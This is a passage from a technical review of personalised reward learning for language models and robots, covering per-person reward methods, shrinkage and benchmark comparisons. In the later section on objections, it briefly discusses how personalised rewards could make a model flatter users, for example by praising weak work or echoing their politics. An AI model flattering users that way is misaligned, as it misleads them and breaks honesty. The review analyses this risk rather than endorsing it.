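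Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, offer a possible reply, which is that reliability weights can also reveal minorities. In their method, everyone labels every pair, with $f_i = 1$ if person $i$ prefers $A$ and −1 if they prefer $B$. The combined label is the sign of

$$\sum_i v_i f_i,$$

where the weights $v_i$ form the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix of the labels. This vector summarises the main pattern of agreement in the group. For the three annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the theory behind the method gives weights in the ratio 4 to 1 to 1, so the best annotator can outvote the other two.

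They tested the method on 300 simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 people, with individual error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. It made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. The advantage was larger when people's error rates varied more.

To test whether their method could detect minorities, Chhan and colleagues simulated a hopping robot and 15 people, of whom 11 cared only about forward speed and 4 only about height. The weights separated the two groups, with a boundary near zero, when the behaviour came from early in the robot's training. With 110 people in one group and 40 in the other, a clustering algorithm found both groups without being given the number of groups. Combining the labels within each group then recovered the majority's preferences without error and the minority's with about 1% error.

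This shows that a record of who gave which label can reveal a group that pooled labels would hide, but it doesn't protect the group. Most of the minority's weights were below zero, so the formula reverses their labels unless someone acts on the finding. The weights also don't reveal people's motives, since they look the same for a small group trying to push the result away from the truth as for a minority with different goals. In the original theory behind the method, a cartel was the first kind of group, and Chhan and colleagues redefined the term to mean the second.

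Detection also depends on which behaviours people compare. Later in training, the same analysis found only one group. By then, faster attempts also tended to be higher, so the two groups gave similar labels. Chhan and colleagues see this as a sign that the robot satisfied both, which is plausible in their experiment, where the robot trained on the average of the two rewards. In an ordinary training loop, the robot would learn mainly from the majority's preferences and might never make the high jumps that the minority wants. The labels could then show little conflict even though the minority was not getting what it wanted.

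A minority whose goal is unrelated to the majority's would be harder to find than one with an opposing goal. If height had no connection with speed, people who cared about height would agree with the majority half of the time and get weights near zero, like people who answer at random. Their agreement with one another could still distinguish them from random answerers, but the leading eigenvector mostly reflects the larger group. One person with unusual values can't be distinguished this way, because nobody else shares those values.

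Asking people some questions twice would help separate unusual tastes from carelessness. To separate unusual tastes from malice, developers could include a few questions with an answer everyone should accept, such as whether a robot that falls over has walked well. These questions would expose someone who reverses every preference, but not someone who just prefers smooth walking. Both checks need labels that Hosseini and colleagues didn't collect in their robot experiments, since each annotator saw different pairs.

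Chhan and colleagues leave open what developers should do once they find a minority. They suggest balancing the groups' goals in one function, letting people set the weight of each goal, or learning a separate reward function for each group.

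## Learning a reward function for each person

Chhan and colleagues' last suggestion, a separate reward function for each group, can be extended to one for each person. The three people whose rankings of the walking clips formed a cycle would then each get a function that fits their own ranking, and the cycle would disappear. But learning each function separately would take too many labels per person. PEBBLE used 1,400 labels from a perfect teacher to learn simulated locomotion, and few people will answer that many questions about a robot's gait. Per-person methods therefore share most of what the model learns across people, and they differ in which parts they share.

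| What people share | Reward of item $x$ for person $h$ | What developers must know |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $R_h(x)$, a separate network for each person | Who gave each label, with enough labels from each person to train a network |
| A network, with a personal vector $w_h$ | $w_h \cdot f(x)$ | Who gave each label, and a few labels from each new person |
| A few group rewards | $R_{k(h)}(x)$, where $k(h)$ is the person's group | Each person's group, or enough of their labels to infer it |
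| One reward model that also receives the person's earlier labels $D_h$ | $R(x, z)$, with $z$ computed from $D_h$ | Which labels came from the same person |

With separate networks, one person's labels aren't used to learn anyone else's reward function. The other designs use a person's labels to select or blend what the model has learned from everyone. *PrefMoE* is not on the list because it adapts to the behaviour in a clip and gives everyone the same reward.

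To learn a reward function for each person, developers need a number that links labels from the same person, but they don't need names. HelpSteer2 doesn't include such a number, so developers can't use it for this purpose. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) points out that standard personal reward models generally rely on a persistent identifier or a log of past interactions, which a service won't have for a new user.

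### Shared features, personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a simple version of the personal vector. A network turns each item into $d$ numbers, its features $f(x)$, which are the same for everyone. Each person has $d$ weights, and their reward is the weighted sum

$$R_h(x) = w_h \cdot f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{hj}\, f_j(x).$$

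Researchers call such methods low-rank because, in a table of rewards with one row per person and one column per item, each row would be a mixture of the same $d$ rows.

To train the model, Barreto and colleagues take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs $d$ numbers. Each annotator gets a weight vector. When person $h$ prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(w_h \cdot (f(a) - f(b))\right),$$

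and gradient descent adjusts the features and everyone's weights together. Nobody has to say what the features should be or explain their own preferences.

Suppose the model has learned two features of the walking clips, speed and step height. Clip $A$ has features $(2, 1)$, $B$ has $(1, 2)$, and $C$, in which the robot hardly moves, has $(0, 0)$. These weights reproduce the three rankings that no shared reward could fit:

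| Person | Weight on speed | Weight on step height | Reward of $A$ | Reward of $B$ | Reward of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | −4 | −5 | 0 |

The three weight vectors average to zero, so every clip has an average reward of zero. This is the same tie that pooled labels produced.

Real features rarely have such clear meanings. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it changes no reward, and neither does mixing features together if everyone's weights are adjusted to match. Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each feature as a criterion that people use, but the labels alone don't determine a unique set of criteria.

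Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) developed almost the same model at the same time in *LoRe*. In their model, each person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so each person's reward function is a blend of the shared functions. This stops the weights from growing without limit but restricts whom the model can represent. With two shared functions, each person is a point on a line between them, and the preference for any pair can switch only once along that line. In the cycle, each person is outvoted by the other two on one pair, so nobody can lie between the other two. LoRe therefore needs three shared functions to reproduce the cycle.

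### Fitting a new person

For a new person, we keep the features fixed and learn only the weights. This is logistic regression, whose loss has no suboptimal local minima. With very few labels, it needs a penalty on large weights, because doubling weights that agree with every label always improves the fit. The table uses the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ with $\lambda = 0.5$. The new person's true weights are 1 for speed and 2 for step height, so they prefer $B$ to $A$ and $A$ to $C$.

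| Labels from the new person | Fitted weights | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| $B$ over $A$ | −0.52, 0.52 | $B$, $C$, $A$ |
| $B$ over $A$, then $A$ over $C$ | 0.19, 1.01 | $B$, $A$, $C$ |
| $B$ over $A$, then $C$ over $A$ by mistake | −1.01, 0.19 | $C$, $B$, $A$ |

After two correct labels, the model ranks all three clips correctly and gives $B$ a 90% chance of being preferred to $C$, a pair the person never saw. But it weights step height five times as heavily as speed, while the person weights it only twice as heavily. It would therefore rank a very fast clip with features $(4, 1)$ below $B$, although this person values that clip at 6 and $B$ at 5. If one of the two labels is wrong, the model does worse and ranks the person's least favourite clip first, because there are too few correct labels to outweigh the mistake.

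Barreto and colleagues ran a larger test on new people, using simulated annotators who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a chatbot's response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model learned its own features from about 61,000 comparisons. With 32 features and 10 labels from each of 500 new annotators, it predicted their preferences correctly about 70% of the time. Accuracy was good with 30 labels and rose only slightly after that.

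They also refitted the last layer of an ordinary shared reward model to each new person's 10 labels. This did no better than leaving the model alone, which suggests that a model has to learn its features from data that records who gave each label. Two language models of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, performed at about chance when given the same 10 labels in their prompts. However, the part of the test that involved counting adverbs may have been unusually hard for language models, because people rarely choose that way.

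Whether to collect many labels from a few people or a few labels from many is a practical question, and Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that helps with it. For $m$ people with $n$ labels each, the main term in the gap between the training loss and the loss across the whole population grows with the square root of

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right),$$

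where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies between one person's labels, and $V_{\text{between}}$ how much the average loss varies between people. If these are 0.2 and 0.05, 1,000 labels from 10 people give a gap about 3.4 times as large as 1,000 labels from 200 people. More labels from the same 10 people can't remove the second term.

The bound is lowest when each person labels one pair, but each person has to label several for the model to learn which preferences go together. With only one label per person, a record of who gave which label adds no information to the pooled labels.

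### Groups and ideal points

A mixture model assumes that people fall into a few groups, each with its own reward function. Training alternates between estimating each person's group and fitting each group's reward. For a new person, the probability of belonging to group $k$ is proportional to the group's size $\pi_k$ times the probability that its reward gives to their labels:

$$P(k \mid D_h) \propto \pi_k \prod_{(a, b) \in D_h} \sigma\left(R_k(a) - R_k(b)\right),$$

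where each pair lists the preferred item first. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one that wants speed and one that wants smoothness. If each of a person's labels has an 80% chance under the first reward and a 20% chance under the second, three such labels put the person in the first group with 98% probability. Few methods need so little data, but someone who wants speed on flat ground and smoothness on stairs fits neither group.

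*PAL* (2024) softens the groups into prototypes. Each person has an ideal point, which is a weighted average of $K$ learned prototypes $p_k$, and items closer to that point get a higher reward:

$$a_h = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{hk}\, p_k, \qquad R_h(x) = -\lVert g(x) - g(a_h) \rVert^2.$$

Here $g$ is a learned network that all people share. An ideal point suits tastes for a moderate amount of something. Someone who likes answers of about 200 words will prefer 250 words to both 50 and 600. A single weight on length can't represent this, because it would make longer answers always better or always worse. As in LoRe, the weights are positive and add up to 1, so a person whose ideal lies beyond all the prototypes gets the nearest blend of them. Bose and colleagues show that another version of PAL, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, is a special case of their formula.

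### Variational preference learning

The methods so far fit some numbers to each new person. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) instead trains an encoder network that computes these numbers directly from the person's labels. Each training step of this method, variational preference learning (VPL), works as follows.

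1. **Choose a person.** The system draws a few comparisons that one person has labelled, usually two to eight in the language experiments.
2. **Encode the labels.** The encoder reads each pair together with the choice, combines the results and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian. The variance represents how unsure the encoder is about the person.
3. **Draw a latent vector.** The system draws $z$ from this Gaussian.
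4. **Predict.** The reward model receives $z$ together with each item, and the difference between two rewards predicts which item this person prefers.
5. **Update.** Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to lower the loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(R(a, z) - R(b, z)\right) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\right),$$

where $q$ is the encoder's Gaussian and $p$ a fixed or learned reference distribution.

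Xue and colleagues use almost the same penalty, but their latent vector describes one step of the robot's behaviour, while the vector here describes a person. A new person answers a few questions, and the encoder turns the answers into that person's vector, $z$, without further training. The policy also receives $z$, so one policy can behave differently for different people.

Poddar and colleagues found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of $z$, which made it hard to train one policy for everybody. Their example, that rewards of 100 and 50 fit a preference exactly as well as 50 and 0, shows only that the zero point is arbitrary. The scale itself can differ because more consistent labels produce more widely spaced rewards, as with skilled and unskilled annotators.

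Their remedy is to replace the reward of an item with its average chance of being preferred to other items $b$ from the data:

$$\tilde R(a, z) = \mathbb{E}_b\left[\sigma\left(R(a, z) - R(b, z)\right)\right].$$

Suppose three items have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for one person and 0, 5 and 10 for another. Comparing each item with all three, itself included, changes these rewards to 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 for the first person and 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83 for the second. The second person's range was five times as wide as the first's and is now 1.6 times as wide. The new reward is in effect a Borda count for one person, so it also flattens strong preferences. Because policies are compared by their total reward over many steps, this flattening can change which policy is best.

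The encoder's variance also helps to choose questions. After training, the system searches for the set of comparisons whose answers would reveal the most about $z$, and it can use the same set for every new person. In the simulated control tasks, this method needed about half as many questions to reach the same performance.

Poddar and colleagues used simulated people in all their experiments because no suitable large dataset of diverse people's preferences existed at the time. In the control tasks, the simulated people wanted a robot to reach different places in a maze, put an object in different spots or sort kitchenware by different rules. One version had 100 simulated people, each with their own ranking of five places for a bowl. Policies trained with VPL's rewards succeeded more often than those trained with the other learned rewards.

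For language, they built two datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored on several criteria. In UF-P-2, one type of person always prefers the more helpful response and the other always prefers the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds people who care about truthfulness or following instructions. With the small language model GPT-2, VPL reached 74.8% accuracy on UF-P-2 and 61.5% on UF-P-4. It kept an advantage on noisy answers until about half of a person's answers were flipped, at which point the answers contained no information. But every person at test time belonged to a type seen in training, so these figures don't show how VPL handles a new type.

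### When the model ignores the person

A reward model can receive $z$ and still give rewards that don't depend on it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often suffers posterior collapse, where the encoder gives everyone nearly the same Gaussian and the system reduces to a shared reward model. They measured the share of latent dimensions whose mean varies noticeably between people. On UF-P-4, this share was zero for both language models and all three penalty strengths they tried, and accuracy stayed at about 57%.

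A strong penalty can cause collapse, as it can in the model by Xue and colleagues, but that is unlikely to be the cause here. Identifying one of four types takes at most $\log 4 = 1.39$ nats of information, and at $\beta = 3 \times 10^{-6}$, that much divergence would add only about 0.000004 to the loss. On UF-P-2, VPL also collapsed at one penalty but not at another ten times stronger. Kim and Kim give two explanations that are more plausible. Ambiguous labels make $z$ erratic early in training, so the reward model learns to ignore it. The model can also predict many preferences from the full text of the response, without information about who is choosing.

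To diagnose collapse, Kim and Kim created an imaginary opposite of each person by swapping the preferred and rejected items in every label. A working encoder gave the opposite person a mean with the reverse sign and about the same variance, while a collapsed encoder gave both people the same mean. Kim and Kim then added a loss that encourages opposite means, and changed how the model shapes and uses $z$. With these changes, 77% to 96% of the latent dimensions were active on UF-P-4, and accuracy rose to about 62%.

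Dimensions of $z$ can be active without being useful. On UF-P-2, ordinary VPL with the smaller language model scored 62.0% with no active dimensions and 62.4% with 88% of them active. A more direct way to check whether $z$ is useful is to give the reward model another person's $z$ and see whether its predictions get worse.

### Recent results on unseen people

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine an encoder like VPL's with shared reward functions like LoRe's. Their method, VRF, represents each person and each shared function as a Gaussian in the same space, and gives a function more weight the closer its Gaussian is to the person's. The KL penalty pulls people's Gaussians towards the set of Gaussians for the shared functions rather than towards one standard normal, which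 leaves room for people to differ. When a standard normal was used instead, average accuracy across training and new people fell from 95.3% to 91.7% on simulated people and from 61.8% to 60.2% on the PRISM dataset.

VRF also moves a prediction towards 50% when the functions that matter to a person disagree about a pair. Suppose one function scores the first response higher by 2, another scores the second higher by 1, and the person weights them equally. The average difference is 0.5, which would normally give a 62% chance that the person prefers the first response, but VRF predicts 59%. This is sensible if the equal weights reflect ignorance about the person, but VRF makes the same adjustment for someone who firmly values both qualities equally.

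The table compares VRF with LoRe on people who contributed no training data. PersonalLLM simulates people as blends of ten existing reward models. In TL;DR, paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in PRISM, people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses. The label counts are the ones Bose and colleagues used in their tests.

| Dataset | Labels per new person | LoRe, original test | LoRe, rerun for VRF | VRF |
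|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 9 | 93.3% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| TL;DR | 50 | 66.7% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 71.0% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

VRF wins all three comparisons in its own tests, but LoRe's original scores on real people are higher than VRF's. The two projects used different base models. Bose and colleagues used representations from an existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. LoRe's scores on PRISM differ by 11 points between two tests, much more than VRF's two-point lead, so the base model and test set-up may matter more than the method.

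The scores on PersonalLLM overstate how well both methods work. Its simulated people's preferences are weighted sums of shared reward functions, exactly as LoRe assumes, and each comparison in the test by Bose and colleagues is between a person's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The accuracies of 60% to 70% on real people are a better guide, but those on TL;DR come from small samples. Only 40 workers gave enough labels to be included, as *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also reports, and half of them have to serve as training annotators.

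VRF's clearest advantage is speed. Once the language model has processed a new person's labels, VRF computes their weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that fit the weights by gradient descent take 83 to 114 milliseconds. When tested on PRISM with one to nine labels per person, VRF had its largest lead over PAL, 1.9 points, with one label.

Other recent work tries to learn more from the same few labels. *PerSPL* (2026) adds a shared pool of individual responses that have no preference labels. The model labels these responses separately for each person, so the same response can get different labels, and then trains on them. This could help when the first guess about a person is roughly right, but a mistake like the one in the worked example would spread to the generated labels. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes training the model further at the time of use, instead of only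 showing it a person's past choices or a written summary of them. It evaluates this on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM, so the people are again simulated.

### People who contradict themselves

Even a perfect per-person reward can't predict labels that the person wouldn't repeat. In the ChatGPT study described earlier, people chose the same answer again in 68% of cases. If each choice independently matches the person's usual preference with probability $q$, then

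$$q^2 + (1 - q)^2 = 0.68,$$

which gives $q = 0.8$. No model could then exceed 80% accuracy on their labels, however many it had learned from. Scores of 60% to 70% on real people are therefore closer to the ceiling than they look, although nobody has measured the ceiling for TL;DR or PRISM in this way.

Encoders don't necessarily register such contradictions. VRF turns each label $i$ into a Gaussian with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, then combines them into one Gaussian for the person with variance

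$$\sigma_h^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

The variance of the model's estimate for a person depends on how many labels there are and how informative each one looks by itself, but not on whether they agree. The model therefore becomes more confident about a person even when a new label contradicts an earlier one. For example, two labels with means of 3 and −3 and variances of 1 give a person a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5, the same variance that two labels with identical means would give.

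Boerstler and colleagues found some evidence that a person's standard changes over time. If it does, a fixed vector blends the old standard with the new one. Giving recent labels more weight would help the vector reflect the change, but with four labels per person, discounting the older ones would leave little data. Lee and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

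## A shared reward compared with per-person rewards

A per-person reward function can fit an individual's taste, but it is trained on only that person's few, noisy labels. A shared function is trained on everyone's labels but misses how each person differs from the group. Whether the error from noise or the error from ignoring differences is larger depends on how much people differ, how noisy their labels are and how many labels each person gives.

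### How many labels a personal estimate needs

Suppose we want to estimate how much more a person values a smooth walk than a fast one. This number varies between people with variance $\tau^2$. Each of $m$ people gives $n$ labels. To keep the algebra short, we treat each label as a direct measurement of the labeler's number, with random error of variance $s^2$.

The personal estimate is the average of one person's labels, and its expected squared error is $s^2/n$. The shared estimate is the average of everybody's labels. For a randomly chosen member of the group, its expected squared error is

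$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{mn}.$$

The $\tau^2$ term comes from the person's distance from the group average, and the rest is label noise. Subtracting this from the personal error leaves

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\left(\frac{s^2}{n} - \tau^2\right),$$

which is positive when $n$ is below $s^2/\tau^2$. Below that number of labels, the shared estimate is better for a typical person, however many people take part. With $s^2 = 4$ and $\tau^2 = 0.25$, the crossover is at 16 labels.

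We can also combine the two estimates, giving a weight $w$ to the person's own average and $1 - w$ to the group's. In a large group, the best weight and the resulting error are

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{1}{1/\tau^2 + n/s^2}.$$

This error is smaller than both $\tau^2$ and $s^2/n$ for any number of labels. Statisticians call the method shrinkage because it pulls each personal estimate towards the group mean.

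| Labels per person | Shared error | Personal error | Weight on own labels | Error with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

These are averages over people, so they don't show how the methods perform for someone with unusual taste. For a person 1.5 away from the group mean (three standard deviations), the shared estimate has an error of 2.25, and a personal estimate is more accurate from the second label onwards. With four labels, shrinkage has an error of 1.48, compared with 1.00 for the personal estimate. Shrinkage is therefore best on average but less accurate than a personal estimate for the people who differ most from the group.

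Unlike the measurements in the model, a real label records only which of two items is better, so it carries less information, by an amount that depends on the pair. Taste also has many parts. If ten independent weights describe a person, the same labels must be used to estimate all ten, and the crossover rises roughly tenfold. Learning shared features helps mainly by reducing the number of weights per person. If people form two camps instead of a bell curve, the group mean may suit nobody, and shrinking each estimate towards the nearer camp would be better. The model also omits errors that a person makes consistently, such as judging a clip by its ending. Finally, $s^2$ and $\tau^2$ are unknown, and pooled labels can't separate them, so developers need several labels from each of many people just to find out which side of the crossover they are on.

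### Experiments with many labels per person

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets, each with few people but many labels. P-SOUPS is a synthetic dataset in which people have opposite preferences about expertise, detail and style. From TL;DR, they used the five workers who gave the most labels. In PersonalLLM, eight existing reward models simulated the people. They first measured how much the people in each dataset disagreed.

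| Dataset | People | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | Each person's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| PersonalLLM | 8 | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

Personalisation helped more when people disagreed more. Where they disagreed strongly, accuracy differed by up to 36% between methods, while on TL;DR nearly all methods did about equally well. Training a separate reward model for each person worked well on all three datasets, as expected from the derivation when labels are plentiful. One method did up to 6% better than this. It trains a single network to predict each label both with and without the labeller's identity as an input, which resembles shrinkage.

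The results for people with minority preferences also fit the simple model. One simulated person in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority on only 33% of pairs. The separate reward model captured this person's preferences, but the shared model did not. The method that mixes personal and shared learning had the best average accuracy, but it captured this person's preferences only partly. For this reason, Dong and colleagues argue that researchers should report accuracy for each person.

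### Experiments with few labels per person

Real services usually have far fewer labels from each user. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a benchmark from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. They kept only people with at least five labelled pairs, and only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. Lee and colleagues, whose VRF method we described in the previous section, also tested a shared Bradley–Terry model. In the table, results for the 8-billion-parameter language model come from Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, and results for the 0.6-billion-parameter model come from Lee and colleagues' tests on new people.

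| Dataset | Model size | Labels per person | Shared | VPL | PAL | Another personal method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 8B | 7 | 68.3% | 54.9% | 56.7% | GPO, 56.7% |
| PRISM | 8B | 22 | 64.3% | 58.2% | 54.2% | GPO, 56.5% |
| PRISM | 0.6B | about 10 | 60.2% | 58.8% | 60.8% | VRF, 61.6% |
| TL;DR | 0.6B | 50 | 60.4% | 56.7% | 60.6% | VRF, 62.4% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 0.6B | 9 | 90.5% | 86.9% | 89.3% | VRF, 95.1% |

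(The counts of 7 and 22 are medians and include the pairs used for testing. GPO is a small network trained to predict someone's preferences from a few examples.)

The shared model beat VPL in every comparison and PAL in three of the five. Only VRF clearly beat it, by one to two points on real people's preferences. The shared model's large leads in the 8-billion-parameter comparisons are partly unfair to the personal methods, because Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered data. For Chatbot Arena, it had 23,025 training examples, while the whole filtered benchmark has 1,338 pairs.

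A fairer test in the same work adds personal information to the shared reward model. A language model infers why a person made each choice, keeps the explanations that predict choices correctly and writes a short description of the person. Giving the shared model these descriptions, with or without examples of the person's choices, changed its accuracy by −2.5 to +1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The descriptions may have been too vague to help. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare them with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a chatbot. Even the largest model's descriptions matched the right person in only 56% of cases, compared with 46% to 47% for a random person.

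Newer methods do somewhat better. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an average gain over the previous best result on this benchmark of 2.77% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99% with a 70-billion-parameter one. For comparison, the 95% confidence intervals in Ryan and colleagues' tests of the shared model are about ±5 points on Chatbot Arena and just under ±2 on PRISM.

How much personalisation seems to help also depends on which pairs the test contains. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, the shared model scored 49% to 50% on PersonalLLM, while a shared model scored 90.5% in Lee and colleagues' version. Lee and colleagues paired each person's highest-scoring response with their lowest, and people with different tastes often agree on such pairs. Any shared reward scores about 50% if people split evenly on each pair. On the harder PersonalLLM pairs in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, the paper's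 new method, P-TTT, scored 61% to 63%. P-TTT uses each of a person's past comparisons to adjust a small part of the network for that person. On UF-P-2, which has two types of simulated people, the shared model scored 50% and P-TTT scored 74% to 75%.

These figures don't transfer well between projects. VPL scored 75% on UF-P-2 in its original test, about 62% when Kim and Kim ran it, and 50% in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. The language models differed, but the 25-point spread is much larger than most gains that papers report over a baseline.

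A model can also appear to personalise without learning what the person prefers. *Using Context Is Not Enough* tested reward models that read a person's past choices as part of the prompt. On UF-P-2, these models predicted at least 97% of the training labels but only 52% to 53% of the test labels. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the prompt so that it described a person with the opposite taste, but 86% of the correct predictions stayed the same. The models may have recognised people by the questions they asked. With P-TTT, 78% of predictions changed after the swap.

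### A missing baseline

The shared baseline in these projects is an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled labels. None of the projects describes a shared baseline with an ensemble, a latent constraint or reliability weights. Lee and colleagues average accuracy scores over five runs, but this isn't an ensemble, which would average rewards.

The shared model seems to have needed more regularisation. On TL;DR, its average log loss was 0.76 with 100 training labels per person and 0.73 with 150, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so its confident mistakes raised the loss more than its correct predictions lowered it. On PRISM, its loss was 0.686, barely better than guessing, while VRF's was 0.635. Label smoothing or a stronger penalty would probably reduce this overconfidence, but might not raise accuracy, because rescaling the rewards doesn't by itself change the predicted choices.

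Better training data could matter more than the choice between shared and per-person rewards. In *Personalized RewardBench*, a fine-tuned Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters scored between 57.5% and 60.9% on the three parts of the test. InternLM2, a general-purpose shared reward model with 7 billion parameters, scored between 66.0% and 75.0%. The gap between these two shared models is several times as large as VRF's lead over a shared model on data from real people.

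The comparison between shared and personal rewards is therefore incomplete. A stabilised shared model might close a gap of one or two points on PRISM or TL;DR. On TL;DR, the majority matches each of the five busiest workers on 81% to 87% of labels, though these figures may be somewhat too high because a worker's own vote counts towards the majority. The shared model achieves only about 60%, so disagreement explains only part of its errors. Stabilisation can't help on pairs where people split evenly, as on UF-P-2.

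### The case for personal rewards

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes a general argument that has five main premises and doesn't rely on these benchmarks.

1. People legitimately differ about what makes a response good. One person wants a short definition of a technical term and another wants a long explanation with examples, and neither is mistaken.
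2. Any rule that turns different preferences into one reward involves a choice of values. Gârbacea draws on Arrow's theorem of 1950, which proves that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. She accepts that the theorem does not formally apply to reward learning and uses it as motivation.
3. Current training makes this choice in favour of the majority and of the people who label the data, who are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated.
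4. Personalisation is affordable. A system called S-LoRA, for example, can serve thousands of small personal add-ons to a language model from a single graphics processor.
5. Developers can contain the risks by personalising some behaviour and keeping the rest the same for everyone.

She concludes that language models should learn individual preferences and calls this a "Pareto improvement", meaning it helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off.

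The premise that people's preferences legitimately differ is well supported, at least for matters such as length and style. The claim that nobody loses is harder to defend, because with few labels a personal estimate is worse than a shared one for a typical person, and VPL did worse than the shared model in every test in the table above. Shrinkage avoids this loss on average, but it reduces the benefit to people with minority preferences, which is the motivation for the argument. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, but LaMP is a benchmark for personalised text generation and doesn't measure how well a reward model learns from comparisons.

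Gârbacea's point about value choices also applies to her own proposal, since people disagree about which behaviour should stay the same for everyone. She suggests settling this through open procedures that people can contest, much as legal systems do. Personalisation leaves fewer questions to decide collectively, but those that remain are often the most contentious.

### Objections to personalisation

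Computing time is a weak objection to per-person rewards, because VRF adapts to a new person quickly. Labels are the scarce resource, and cheaper hardware doesn't provide more of them.

Privacy is a more serious concern, because a system can infer someone's politics, health or finances from seemingly harmless preferences. Gârbacea recommends collecting less data and using differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide each person's contribution. Both measures make personal rewards harder to learn. In the simple model, collecting less data lowers $n$ and adding noise raises $s^2$. If the noise doubled $s^2$ from 4 to 8, the crossover would rise from 16 to 32 labels.

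Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation could make flattery worse, because the system learns what each user most wants to hear. Suppose half of the annotators prefer answers that support one side of a political dispute and half prefer the other. These preferences cancel out when the labels are pooled, but a personal reward reflects the preference of its own annotator. Pooling does not protect against flattery that everybody enjoys, such as praise for a weak essay.

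Gârbacea raises the related risk of filter bubbles. A system that always confirms a person's beliefs may stop those beliefs from developing, and people who each use a different version may lose a common set of facts. She replies that pooled training causes the opposite problem, uniformity, and cites a finding by Abdulhai and colleagues that heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This finding is a reason to worry about uniformity, but it doesn't show that a shared reward function caused it. She would require personalised systems to show people a variety of views, and notes that many people don't want to live in a bubble. But if someone picks the agreeable answer in every comparison, the reward model's training data contains no evidence that they want other views.

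Gârbacea answers the objection that detailed profiles make manipulation easier by saying that imposing majority preferences on everyone is also manipulation. This uses the word too broadly, because a shared reward can neglect a person's needs but contains no information about their particular weaknesses.

Some decisions should be the same whoever is asking. Gârbacea sorts decisions mainly by whom they affect. Style, length, format and level of expertise are suitable for personalisation. Value-laden topics and vulnerable users call for safeguards. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and anything that could harm others must not vary. An experiment by Dong and colleagues suggests that the behaviour that should stay fixed needs active protection. They fine-tuned a reward model, already trained for safety and reasoning, on individual people's preferences. Its safety and reasoning scores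 fell by up to 20% on the more divisive datasets and stayed about the same on TL;DR. Personalisation may not be the only cause, because fine-tuning on any new data can weaken the effects of earlier training.

The boundary is also hard to draw. Flattery mostly affects the person who receives it and can look like a matter of tone. In robotics, few choices affect only one person, because a robot in a shared corridor can use only one gait at a time.

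### Combining personal rewards by an explicit rule

For such shared decisions, developers can learn a reward function for each person or group and then combine them by a rule they have chosen. Unlike pooled training, which applies Borda count whether or not anyone intended it, this makes the rule visible and easy to change. For groups with rewards $R_k$ and population shares $\pi_k$, two common rules score an option $x$ by

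$$W_{\text{average}}(x) = \sum_k \pi_k R_k(x), \qquad W_{\text{worst}}(x) = \min_k R_k(x).$$

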